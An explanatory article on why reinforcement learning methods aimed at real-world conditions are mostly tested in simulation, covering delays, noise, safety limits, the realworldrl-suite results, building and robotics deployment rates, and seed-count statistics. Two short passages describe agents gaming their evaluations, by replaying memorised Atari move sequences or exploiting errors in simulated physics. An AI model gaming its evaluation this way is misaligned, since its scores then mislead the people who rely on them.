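# Why reinforcement learning methods built for real-world conditions are rarely tested on physical systems

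## What reinforcement learning is and how a simulator differs from a machine

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being given the right answers. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total score. Such programs have matched or beaten people at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and engineers want to use the same methods to control robots, buildings and industrial plant. Progress on physical systems has been slower. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to assumptions that hold in a simulator but rarely elsewhere: the program can observe the whole system, there are no delays, and bad actions do no damage.

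### The learning loop

Cart-pole, often a beginner's first task, has all the parts. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of such tasks called Gymnasium, specifies it in *Cart Pole*. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At every timestep the program receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It responds with an action, a push of fixed force to the left or right. The simulator computes how the cart and pole move, then returns a new observation and a reward of 1. A run, which researchers call an episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so the best possible score is 500. The example program in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* pushes at random, and the pole soon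 falls.

The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network so that its actions earn more reward. The agent is the program as a whole.

The mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *r*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The four numbers of cart-pole satisfy this assumption, but a single photograph of the pole would not, because it shows the pole's angle without showing which way it is falling. Most machines have sensors that report only part of the state, which makes the process "partially observable",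 so the policy has to work from a history of readings.

The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the return, the total reward from the start onwards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ. The expectation averages over chance in the environment and the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. Those 100 steps take two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second and more than eight hours for a heating controller that acts every five minutes. Researchers often train on the discounted return but report the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes for Atari games.

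### What the standard benchmarks contain

For harder control problems than cart-pole, researchers use jointed figures in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that models bodies with several moving parts and their contact with the ground. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes one of them, a two-legged figure that moves in a flat vertical plane. The policy receives 17 numbers (heights, angles, velocities) and sets the torque at six joints every 8 milliseconds. At each step it earns one point for staying up, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of walking. All of the body's properties are values in a file. Versions 2 to 4 of the task set the friction of the left foot to 1.9 and the right foot to 0.9, and version 5 sets both to 1.9.

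Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Atari benchmark in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which gave learning programs access to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 console. The program typically receives the screen image, picks one of up to 18 joystick and button combinations, and collects the game's points as reward.

These tasks became standard for both scientific and practical reasons. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, argued that without a shared set of tasks nobody could quantify progress on problems where the actions are quantities such as torques. They offered 31 tasks, from cart-pole to a three-dimensional humanoid. For Atari, Machado and colleagues point to the variety of the games, their difficulty for people, and the fact that an independent party made them, so no researcher could shape a game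 to suit a method. Another major reason was a common software interface. OpenAI released Gym in 2016, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper on its successor, call Gym the de facto standard. A learning algorithm written for one task in the library can run on others with little change.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of simulation for a robotics laboratory: nothing breaks, experiments can be repeated exactly, and one computer can simulate thousands of robots at once, faster than real time.

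Exact repetition can reward memorisation. The original Atari benchmark was fully deterministic, so a program could score well by replaying a memorised sequence of joystick moves without reacting to the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of the new one. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot policy can similarly earn a high return in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

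### Turn-based simulators and real-time machines

Gymnasium moves a simulation forward only when a program calls *step*, a command that carries out one action. A real pole would keep falling while the program chose its next push, but the simulated pole stays at the same angle whether that takes a millisecond or an hour.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compare the usual arrangement, which they call turn-based, with a real-time one. In the turn-based scheme, the policy picks an action from state *s*ₜ, and the action applies to that same state. In the real-time scheme, the policy has exactly one timestep to compute, so the action it chooses from *s*ₜ takes effect only at *s*ₜ₊₁, while the previous action is still driving the system. The next state then depends on both the current state and the action already under way, so the policy needs both, and the problem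 becomes mathematically the same as a turn-based one with a constant delay of one step. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, did worse on MuJoCo tasks under the real-time scheme than on the turn-based originals. Both tests ran in simulation, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing and leaves out the friction, wear and other conditions of a physical system.

The assumption that each decision takes one timestep is a simplification. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) drops it. The environment advances one frame at fixed intervals whatever the program does, and applies a fallback action, typically "do nothing", if no new action has arrived. The program may spend several frames on a hard decision, but it loses that time. Hardware builders face the same mismatch. *TriFinger* (2020), which presents an open-source robot for dexterity research, has to reconcile the robot's real-time behaviour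 with the standard decision process before a Gym-style program can control it.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) measured this delay on a robot they built, which works an unmodified Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. About 165 milliseconds passed between a picture appearing on the screen and the joystick making the matching movement, or five frames at their program's rate of 30 frames a second. That figure excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

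The distinction matters more for some systems than others. A few milliseconds of computing make a practical difference for a walking robot, but not for a building's control system, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note may have minutes to make each decision.

### Delay, noise, changed dynamics and safety limits

Computing time is only one source of delay. With an observation delay, a reading reaches the policy late. With an action delay, a command takes effect late, as when a shower stays cold for some seconds after someone turns the tap. With a reward delay, the score arrives late, as when a household turns down its thermostat and learns what it saved only when the bill comes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulate all three with a buffer that holds back the observation, action or reward for a set number of steps. They also distinguish latency, the time from an observation to the resulting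 action, from throughput, the number of observations the program can handle per second. A program with too little throughput has to repeat its last action until it catches up.

If a controller runs 50 times a second and each command takes effect 60 milliseconds after the sensor reading it is based on, every command acts on information three 20-millisecond steps old. A pole tipping at one radian (57 degrees) a second would tip a further 3.4 degrees during that delay, more than a quarter of the 12 degrees at which a cart-pole episode ends. Three earlier commands would also move the cart during the delay, and the reading would not show their effects. If the delay is constant, it follows from Ramstedt and Pal's construction that giving the policy those three commands along with the reading restores the Markov assumption.

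Sensor noise is random error in the readings the policy receives, as when a bathroom scale gives a different weight each time the same person steps on it. Actuator noise is random error in how the machine carries out a command. Simulated tests commonly add random numbers from a bell curve to the readings and the commands. Aljalbout and colleagues object that disturbances on real machines are correlated in time and space, which independent random numbers do not capture. Sensors also fail outright, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulate readings that temporarily freeze or drop out.

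When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state no longer has the effect it had in training. A car full of luggage takes longer to stop than an empty one. On a robot, the cause may be a worn joint, a different floor, or a battery whose voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver. In simulation, researchers change the dynamics by altering a physical parameter, such as the length of the pole in cart-pole or the friction under a walker's feet.

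A safety constraint is a limit that the system must respect whatever the reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' version of cart-pole restricts the cart's position, its acceleration, and the speed of the pole when it is nearly upright. In the usual formal setting, the constrained Markov decision process, the system maximises reward while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits.

Researchers have added such difficulties to benchmarks almost from the start. Duan and colleagues included versions of their five basic tasks with noisy observations and delayed actions, and other versions whose physical parameters changed between episodes.

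### Three tests that are easy to confuse

The sim-to-real gap is the difference in a policy's behaviour between the simulator and the machine. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as the absolute difference between the policy's expected returns in the two environments. They distinguish it from the "reality gap", which is the mismatch between the environments themselves. A policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if the inaccuracies do not affect its behaviour. A small sim-to-real gap does not show that a policy works, since one that falls over immediately in both environments has a gap near zero. Domain randomisation, a common way to narrow the gap, trains the policy across many simulators with randomly varied physical parameters so that it cannot depend on any single set of values.

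Suppose a team has a new method for legged robots whose commands take effect late. The team can train a policy in a simulator with an added delay and score it in the same simulator. A good result shows that the method copes with delay as the simulator models it. A paper with "real-world" in its title may still use this kind of test. For example, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the realworldrl-suite, a benchmark that consists entirely of simulated tasks.

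The team can also train the policy in the simulator, copy it to a robot and score it there. This tests the policy against the robot's actual delay and everything else the simulator modeled inaccurately. It does not show that the method could have learned on the robot, because training ended before the robot moved and the simulator could supply far more experience than a robot can.

The policy can also learn on the robot itself. The method then has to learn from little data, on hardware that can break, while its actions are at their worst. Javed and colleagues describe this approach as less common in robotics than training in simulation or on recordings of human operators. Its advantage is that the policy learns on the same machine it will control, so there is no sim-to-real gap to close.

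A result obtained on one physical machine may not hold on another. Javed and colleagues trained policies on six Atari games for six hours using one joystick robot, then moved them to a second robot of identical build. Scores fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle still moved in the right direction but consistently missed the ball by a small margin.

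## How often robustness results stop at simulation

Researchers who propose methods for coping with delay, noise or safety limits mostly test them only in simulation. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) concluded this in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, after reviewing work on real-world difficulties in deep reinforcement learning, the branch that uses neural networks. Percentages from building control support this conclusion. Robotics is more mixed, and researchers in some areas of it routinely test on physical machines.

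### Methods aimed at a named challenge

Garau-Luis and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the nine challenges that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had defined and extended the list to 18. Delay, safety and changing dynamics are on it, and so are less physical difficulties, such as tasks for which nobody has specified a reward. Under each challenge they listed the methods that other researchers had proposed, and they sorted these into thirteen types of approach. They concluded that the field understands each challenge well in isolation, but they named five gaps:

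- Most test tasks involve control, and robots in particular, although many real problems consist of optimisation, design or recommendation.
- Most papers treat one challenge at a time, whereas real systems present several at once, and these interact.
- Few papers follow a simulated result with a test in the real world.
- Comparisons between methods rarely help an engineer decide which one to use.
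- Almost nobody studies operation after deployment, when performance may degrade.

The evidence for the third gap comes from the test environments. Most of the cited studies choose from the same eight, including MuJoCo and the Atari games, and all eight are simulations. Real-world testing is usually "left as future work". So although the field leans heavily towards robotics, the robots in the first gap are mostly simulated figures like the two-legged walker.

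Garau-Luis and colleagues judge that prototypes substantially outnumber reported deployments. This is an expert judgement, as they don't report how many papers include a physical test and how many don't, or explain how they chose the papers. They hold this view despite describing several systems that did leave the simulator. A robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube after training in simulation, a four-legged robot learned a stable gait from scratch in about two hours, and Google Loon replaced the controller that kept its high-altitude balloons on station with a learned one.

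The roboticists Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) described the field similarly in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that a large portion of deep reinforcement learning research had gone into video games and simulated control, which do not connect with the constraints of learning in real environments. They drew on case studies from their own robots, so this too is an informed impression.

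### Percentages from building control

Wang and Hong (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for building controls*, found that 11% of existing studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in real ones. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) studies published since 2019, puts the share at 23%.

The difference between these two numbers could come entirely from which studies each review included, so it isn't evidence of a doubling. Wang and Hong covered building controls in general, while the other review covered only HVAC, and their periods overlap, since Wang and Hong's review appeared in July 2020. In both samples, at least three-quarters of the studies did not include a test in a real building.

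In *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for practical deployments and found them rarer than simulation studies, though they gave no percentage. They also found that long-term tests were lacking and that studies tended to control only heating or only cooling, although a building's management system handles much more.

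Any such share depends on what counts as a real building. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* compares a learned controller with a rule-based one in a building test facility. The facility has physical pipes and fans, but it differs from an office whose occupants open windows and complain. A trial may also cover only part of a building, and the title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states the risk. One possible cause of the overestimate is that a room kept cooler in winter draws heat through the wall from its neighbours, and a trial that meters only that room misses their higher consumption.

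Tests in real buildings also differ in what the learned policy controls. The standard industrial controller, PID, adjusts a valve or fan according to the present error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) distinguish four roles for a learned policy. It can tune the PID controller, replace it, work with a controller that plans ahead using a model, or choose the temperature settings that the PID controller follows. A review could describe both a policy that sets a target of 21 °C and a policy that moves the valve itself as "applied in a real building", although direct control of the valve leaves far more room for damage.

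### Traffic signals, and what a two-way count hides

The 11% and 23% figures are for buildings and can't be used to estimate the share in traffic signals, power grids or process control. *The Real Deal* (2022) reviews the challenges of moving learned traffic signal control towards real-world use. Even a good count for that field would need careful reading, as one recent study shows.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) evaluates its controller in simulation. The simulation models a real intersection and its road network, using hourly vehicle counts recorded there by the Kuwait Ministry of Interior's road sensors. But several parameters keep the simulator's default values and aren't calibrated against field measurements, and every simulated driver obeys the lights.

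A reviewer sorting papers into "simulated" and "real" would group this study with one that used cart-pole, even though this study used data from the place where the controller would work and cart-pole simulates a frictionless track. A figure such as 11% therefore gives the proportion of studies tested in a building, but little indication of how close the other 89% came to such a test.

### Where robotics tests on hardware

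In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) used a finer scale, grading robotics papers by the most realistic conditions under which a method had worked. They modelled their six levels on the levels of automated driving and on the readiness scales engineers use for new technology. The right-hand column below is an illustration and not part of their definitions.

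| Level | Where the method has worked | What this might mean for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only | A simulated body on simulated ground |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions | One flat laboratory floor |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions | Several surfaces, loads and pushes in the laboratory |
| 3 | Confined real-world operating conditions | A fixed route through one factory |
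| 4 | Diverse, representative real-world operating conditions | Many sites, in varied weather and terrain |
| 5 | Commercial products | Standard software on a robot that customers buy |

Tang and colleagues count Levels 1 to 5 as at least some real-world success. Four-legged walking is their clearest case of a mature skill. Early learned policies walked on flat indoor floors without cameras. Later ones crossed slippery, soft and broken ground, climbed stairs and did parkour. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported using deep reinforcement learning to control their four-legged robots, for work that includes industrial inspection and rescue. But researchers had shown jumping and recovery from falls only on flat surfaces.

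Other skills rank lower. Two-legged robots had walked outdoors and climbed stairs, but in fewer studies and with more limited abilities. Most tests of small four-rotor drones took place indoors, in controlled spaces without obstacles, although one learned policy raced at the level of human champions. Learned driving had few real-world successes. In one, researchers put a cruise-control policy on 100 vehicles to smooth highway traffic and limited its commands with hand-set thresholds for safety.

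Some parts of robotics resemble the general pattern that Garau-Luis and colleagues describe. Tang and colleagues report that most work on steering a robot by camera stays in simulation, and that very few researchers have shown a real robot following spoken or written directions through a building. They also give low grades to work on robots that work with people, ranging from simulation only to confined real-world conditions. The grades for walking, navigation and handling objects range from limited laboratory conditions to diverse real-world ones.

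Of the survey's 41 papers on locomotion, which covers walking and drone flight, 36 trained the policy entirely in simulation and ran it on the machine with no further learning. Three added some learning on the machine, and two used no simulator. A hardware result for a walking robot therefore usually tests transfer from simulation and seldom tests learning on the robot. In contrast, about half of the 41 papers on robot arms and hands used no simulator in training.

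Some robustness results come from hardware. Learned controllers have kept drones hovering more robustly than PID controllers, although they tend to follow a set path less accurately than carefully designed optimisation-based controllers. In industrial assembly, Luo and colleagues found learned policies more robust to disturbances than solutions from commercial integrators, the firms that set up robots for factories.

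### What the robotics grades leave open

The survey cannot be used to estimate what share of robotics papers include a hardware test, because Tang and colleagues set out to cover work that already had some real-world success. Tests on a robot are normal in the work they reviewed on four-legged walking, but the survey does not show whether they are normal across everything published on the subject.

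The grades also involve some guesswork. Tang and colleagues had only the experiments that each paper reported, and many papers described a single real-world trial. They say the grading "can be subjective". Companies had shown two-legged robots with more advanced skills, but had published no technical reports showing whether the robots used reinforcement learning. The grade for two-legged robots is the most likely to be out of date, because the survey dates from August 2024 and Tang and colleagues expected new humanoid hardware to speed up work in that area.

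A high level does not mean that a robustness claim was tested, either. A robot crossing a wet building site faces delay, sensor noise and changing ground together. If it stays upright, the whole system coped with that combination, but the result does not show how much the part designed for delay contributed. Garau-Luis and colleagues looked mainly at papers that isolate a challenge and propose a remedy, while Tang and colleagues looked at papers that teach a robot a skill. Both accounts can be right, because a field can have many robots that work outdoors and still have few direct tests of its remedies for delay.

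The two kinds of paper sometimes overlap. Garau-Luis and colleagues list a method by Riedmiller and colleagues among the remedies for long tasks with rare rewards, and Tang and colleagues record that method as trained on a real robot. The phrase "in most cases" allows for such exceptions, but without a count nobody can say how many there are.

### Reasons for stopping at simulation

The Kuwait traffic study itself states a practical condition, approval from the relevant traffic authority. The other reasons here are reviewers' inferences about whole fields.

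Garau-Luis and colleagues point out that it is very hard to build a physical benchmark that all researchers can use. They also blame domain tailoring, in which a team fits its method to one narrow scenario to beat earlier results. They think operators hesitate because a prototype seldom covers the full range of conditions a service has to handle (the "operation space" in the paper's terms).

Tang and colleagues cite the price of two-legged robots. They also say that drones and two-legged robots are more likely than four-legged robots to fail catastrophically after a control error. A robot that learns to work with a person also needs that person's continuous attention.

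Wang and Hong name three barriers to using these controllers in buildings: the time and data that training takes, the controllers' security and robustness, and how poorly a controller trained for one building generalises to others. According to the later HVAC review, controllers are trained with too little variety in weather, electricity prices and occupancy, so they need repeated and expensive retraining before they can go into a building.

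The history of walking robots gives some support to the idea that cost limits physical testing. Tang and colleagues observe that research on four-legged robots picked up once cheap ones came on the market, and that shared software followed. But four-legged robots are also inherently more stable, so price does not fully explain the increase in research.

The lack of a physical test is a reason to doubt a claim of robustness if the team held back because its controller was not robust enough to run in a building, which is one of Wang and Hong's barriers. If the team had no robot or no permit, the missing test is not evidence about whether its method works.

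## The view that each challenge should first be isolated in simulation

Some researchers would start in simulation even with access to a physical system, because such a system presents all its difficulties at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who hold this view, built their suite of simulated tasks to reproduce the difficulties of complex real systems in a simpler setting, where researchers could study them methodically.

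### What isolation makes possible

In a simulator, a researcher can vary only the delay and keep the robot, its sensors and the ground the same. If the score drops, the delay is the cause. A robot's fall on a wet building site would not show whether the delay caused it.

In simulation, the researcher can also set how severe a challenge is. Scores at delays of 0, 3, 6 and 9 steps show how quickly a method deteriorates and at what delay it stops working. A real robot's sensors, wiring and motors cause a delay that an engineer can increase but rarely remove, so there is usually no delay-free score to compare with.

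Other laboratories can then download the task and repeat the test with the same code and delay. Hardware is harder to copy, as Javed and colleagues found when their Atari policies scored lower on a second robot built identically.

The last argument is that when a team tailors its method to one machine, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the tailoring. A shared task that belongs to no application leaves less room for tailoring. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) comes close to stating this as an aim, since its simulated tasks are meant to let researchers compare algorithms "regardless of any specific domain knowledge".

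We can only infer this motive for Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, but it fits their argument. They describe delays in a robot arm, a system that helps doctors choose treatments, and a service that recommends items to users. The arm's sensors and motors lag, a treatment may take hours or months to show its effect, and a user may respond to a recommendation long after seeing it. If the same difficulty recurs across such different systems, a general remedy is more useful than one fitted to a single arm.

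The examples also show a weakness in this argument, because a remedy for one kind of delay may do nothing for another. A robot arm with a lag of milliseconds has to act on old information, while a doctor who sees a patient improve after three months has to work out which of several treatments helped.

### The nine challenges

The list of challenges first appeared a year before the suite. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observed that researchers had worked on the challenges individually but had done little work on algorithms that address all of them. They proposed a "toy-problem" as a testbed, a simulated humanoid modified to present all nine challenges. Its friction and masses would change from one episode to the next, its commands would wait in a queue before taking effect, and the physics would run in real time. People would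 judge how well they understood the policy's behaviour.

In 2020 a larger team turned the proposal into software, the realworldrl-suite. It contains eight tasks for four simulated bodies: a cart-pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. All are MuJoCo tasks from the existing DeepMind Control Suite. The new software alters the signals that pass between the task and the learning program, or the simulated body itself.

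| Challenge | How the 2020 suite represents it |
|---|---|
| Learning from limited data | Measures the reward lost before the policy settles |
| Delays | Holds back observations, actions or rewards |
| Many inputs and outputs | Adds meaningless random readings |
| Constraints | Counts violations of limits on position, speed or force |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Adds noise, sensor faults and changes to the body |
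| Several objectives at once | Mixes the task's reward with a reward for meeting constraints |
| Deciding in real time | Delays actions or repeats them |
| Learning from recorded data | Supplies fixed recordings made by partly trained policies |
| Explaining decisions to operators | Not included |

### How the suite creates each difficulty

Researchers set the delay separately for observations, actions and rewards. For noise, they choose the standard deviation, or spread, of the bell curve. For sensor faults, they set the probability that a reading fails and the number of steps the fault lasts. A "stuck" sensor repeats its last value, and a "dropped" one reports zero.

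Researchers choose a schedule for changing properties of the body, such as the length of the walker's thigh. One schedule picks a new value at random for each episode. Another raises the value gradually and then resets it, to imitate equipment that wears out until someone repairs it.

Constraints are yes-or-no conditions that the suite checks at every step. The four-legged robot, for example, must keep its joint angles and speeds within limits, stay upright, and avoid striking the ground too hard with its feet. A single number between 0 and 1 tightens or loosens the limits. The policy can receive the results of these checks as extra inputs.

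### What happened when one thing changed at a time

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, which were among the strongest on the original tasks. In both, one neural network, the policy, chooses actions, and a second, the critic, estimates the rewards that will follow. D4PG adjusts the policy in the direction the critic predicts will raise the reward, and the resulting policy always takes the same action for the same reading. DMPO samples several possible actions and trains the policy to favour the better ones, but the policy's choices remain partly random.

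They ran each algorithm on one task per body, for 30,000 episodes and with five random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a run, such as the network's starting values, so five seeds give five independent runs. The reported score is normally the average over the last 100 episodes. If a robot's episodes lasted 20 seconds each, a single 30,000-episode run of one algorithm at one setting would take about a week of continuous operation.

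Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested eight delays, from 0 to 20 steps, on observations and actions. Scores fell as the delay grew, and late observations did about as much harm as late actions. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, 20 steps would be 0.4 seconds. Reward delay mattered much less, and the researchers suggest that a late reward can still be credited to the action that earned it. In most tasks, scores did not drop significantly until the reward delay reached 100 steps, but the humanoid's performance degraded quickly.

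The other results also varied between bodies. When each action had to last several steps, the four-legged robot coped better than the cart-pole or the walker, although it has more joints to control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its natural stability. The result is consistent with experience on real robots, where learned walking matured first on four legs.

Extra random readings barely affected the final scores, though they sometimes slowed learning. Sensor faults reduced performance significantly, and at low rates a dropped sensor reduced it more than a stuck one. Changes to the body after training could make a policy fail completely. If the body also varied during training, learning slowed as the range of variation widened.

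D4PG could not learn from recorded data. An algorithm designed for such data performed decently on the walker and the four-legged robot but failed on the cart-pole and the humanoid.

It is unclear whether DMPO is more stable than D4PG. According to the results section, DMPO was less stable after learning on every task except cart-pole, but the paper's conclusion describes it as significantly more stable. Other researchers can rerun the comparison because the suite is public, which is one of the advantages that defenders of simulation claim for it.

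### What happened when the challenges came together

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also combined the perturbations at three levels of difficulty. The easy level delays observations and actions by three steps and rewards by ten. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives each reading a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. It also adds ten random readings and varies one property of the body. At the hard level, observations and actions arrive nine steps late and rewards 40 steps late. The noise is ten times as large, faults are ten times as likely and last ten steps, and each action lasts three steps.

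The average scores, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Task | Algorithm | No added challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cart-pole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Two-legged walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Two-legged walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Four-legged robot | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
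| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The drop at the easy level is the most informative result, because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had chosen settings at which the algorithms still scored close to their best when they faced each difficulty alone. Combining those settings roughly halved the scores on the cart-pole and the walker and left the humanoid's score close to zero under DMPO.

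### Whether passing these tests would make a method deployable

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that an approach that met all nine challenges would be "applicable" to many real problems. In their 2020 paper they went further, writing that they believe such an approach "would be readily deployable in a large number of real world problems".

The argument for isolating each challenge first justifies testing in the suite only if the simulated perturbations resemble real ones, the list of challenges covers everything important, and methods that succeed on each challenge alone still succeed when the challenges occur together.

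The combined scores show that success on single challenges may not carry over to several at once. An algorithm can do well with a three-step delay and with mild noise separately, but badly with both plus a few sensor faults. Testing a method against delay alone therefore gives little idea of how it would do on a machine that also has noisy sensors.

But D4PG and DMPO contain no special remedies for these challenges, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tuned both algorithms on the unmodified tasks. The scores show that the difficulties compound for a standard learner, not whether they also compound for methods designed to resist them. There are reasons to expect that one difficulty would sometimes interfere with the remedy for another. For example, actuator noise would undermine the remedy for constant delay that follows from Ramstedt and Pal's construction, because the policy's recent commands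 would no longer describe exactly what the motors did.

The combined test also leaves out competing objectives and safety constraints, although the tables' captions refer to "all challenges". It provides 30,000 episodes to learn from, so data is not scarce. Because safety constraints are missing, a method could rank first even after exceeding the machine's limits thousands of times.

Garau-Luis and colleagues later doubled the list of nine challenges to 18. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention another candidate, systems whose sensors or possible actions change over time, as when someone fits a robot with a new tool. They also set aside practical obstacles, such as how to recognise whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. The nine challenges are still real, but a longer list weakens the inference that a method meeting them is ready to deploy.

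The most doubtful part is how closely the simulated challenges resemble real conditions. The simulated delay is a fixed number of steps, whereas a computer running several jobs may respond quickly at one moment and slowly at the next. In simulation, each sensor reading fails independently, but a loose connector on a robot can cut off several sensors together. Aljalbout and colleagues' objection to independent random noise applies here too.

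Some settings look harsher than anything a machine would normally face. The suite adds noise of the same size to every reading, whatever the reading measures. If a reading is a joint angle in radians, the hard level's standard deviation of 1.0 amounts to 57 degrees. If the hard level's 10% chance of a ten-step fault applies to each working sensor at every step, each sensor is out of action about half the time.

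The changes to the body are even less realistic. At the hard level, the four-legged robot's shin can be more than five times its normal length. Real robots wear out, carry loads and walk on different floors, but their legs stay the same length. For the humanoid, the paper lists a normal joint damping of 0.1 and an "easy" range of 0.6 to 0.8, so even at the easy level the joints are at least six times as resistant as usual. This may explain part of the humanoid's collapse at that level.

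These settings weaken the case for starting in simulation. A method may pass the tests and still fail on a machine whose delay varies, or fail them despite being adequate for a machine with ordinary sensors. The suite lets researchers choose other values, so the fault lies more in the published settings than in the approach, but choosing realistic values requires measurements from a real machine.

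### The objection that the tasks are toys

Salaorni and colleagues describe the standard simulated libraries as "artificial playgrounds" that supply endless data and make exploration harmless. They argue that skill at these tasks does not necessarily reflect skill at real ones. They include the realworldrl-suite among the collections that add some real-world difficulties to virtual environments without addressing real problems directly.

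The 2019 paper gives grounds for a similar objection. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that for real systems "there is rarely a good simulator", and gave data-centre cooling plants and the handling of soft objects as examples of systems too complex to model properly. For these, learning has to use data from the real system. A simulated benchmark can imitate that situation by restricting the data, but it still includes only the physics that its developers were able to program.

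The best reply comes from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), who are themselves critical of benchmarks. In *Position*, they distinguish benchmarking, which ranks algorithms by score, from "scientific testing", which uses controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. They deliberately chose a simple task for scientific testing because it removes other possible explanations for the result.

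Their example uses a small grid of four rooms. A goal ten steps from the start is worth 5 points, and another goal 17 steps away is worth 10. They compared several ways of making a program explore, including a bonus for unfamiliar actions and a rule that starts the program more often in places it has rarely visited. Because the grid is small, they could calculate the best achievable result from every position and measure how far each learned policy fell short. Varying the starting place improved the policy over a larger part of the grid, but none of the methods came close to the best result everywhere. Comparing total scores from the usual starting point would not have shown this.

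By this standard, the delay experiments in the realworldrl-suite are useful even though a cart-pole is a toy. They show, for example, that late rewards and late observations affect the same algorithm very differently, which can help an engineer decide which delay to investigate first on a machine. But the four-room experiment tests only an algorithm. Whether a method keeps a robot upright when its motors lag also depends on the robot, and this is harder to determine in a simpler simulator.

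### The objection that five runs are too few

The second objection is statistical, and it applies to simulated tests even if nobody intends to use the result on a physical system. The same algorithm can score well with one random seed and badly with another, so a new method may appear better than existing ones by chance.

Jordan and colleagues measured how many runs a reliable comparison needs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms on each of 14 classic tasks about 334,000 times to closely approximate the true performance. They then drew small samples from these results, treating each sample as a separate research project, and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should miss the true value no more than 5% of the time.

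When every task counted equally, the intervals met that standard only with more than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and task. A stricter scheme weights the tasks so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weighting favours it. Its intervals were valid with fewer seeds but were too wide to distinguish the algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm under that scheme could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead on every task.

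Highly cited papers often use one, three or five random seeds. The realworldrl-suite experiments used five, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues decided not to test two other popular algorithms because the thousands of additional runs would have had too large an environmental impact.

This matters less when the effect is large, because large differences are easier to detect. D4PG's walker score fell from 983 to 514, a drop several times its standard deviation of 70. Five runs are probably enough to show that the combined challenges do harm, but they are not enough to rank methods with similar scores. At the easy level, D4PG scored 482 on cart-pole and DMPO 464, with standard deviations of 85 and 89. Researchers who propose a new method usually need such a ranking to show that it beats existing ones. In a survey of 144 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference,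 Jordan and colleagues found performance comparisons of this kind in 91% and experiments on how an algorithm works in only 35%.

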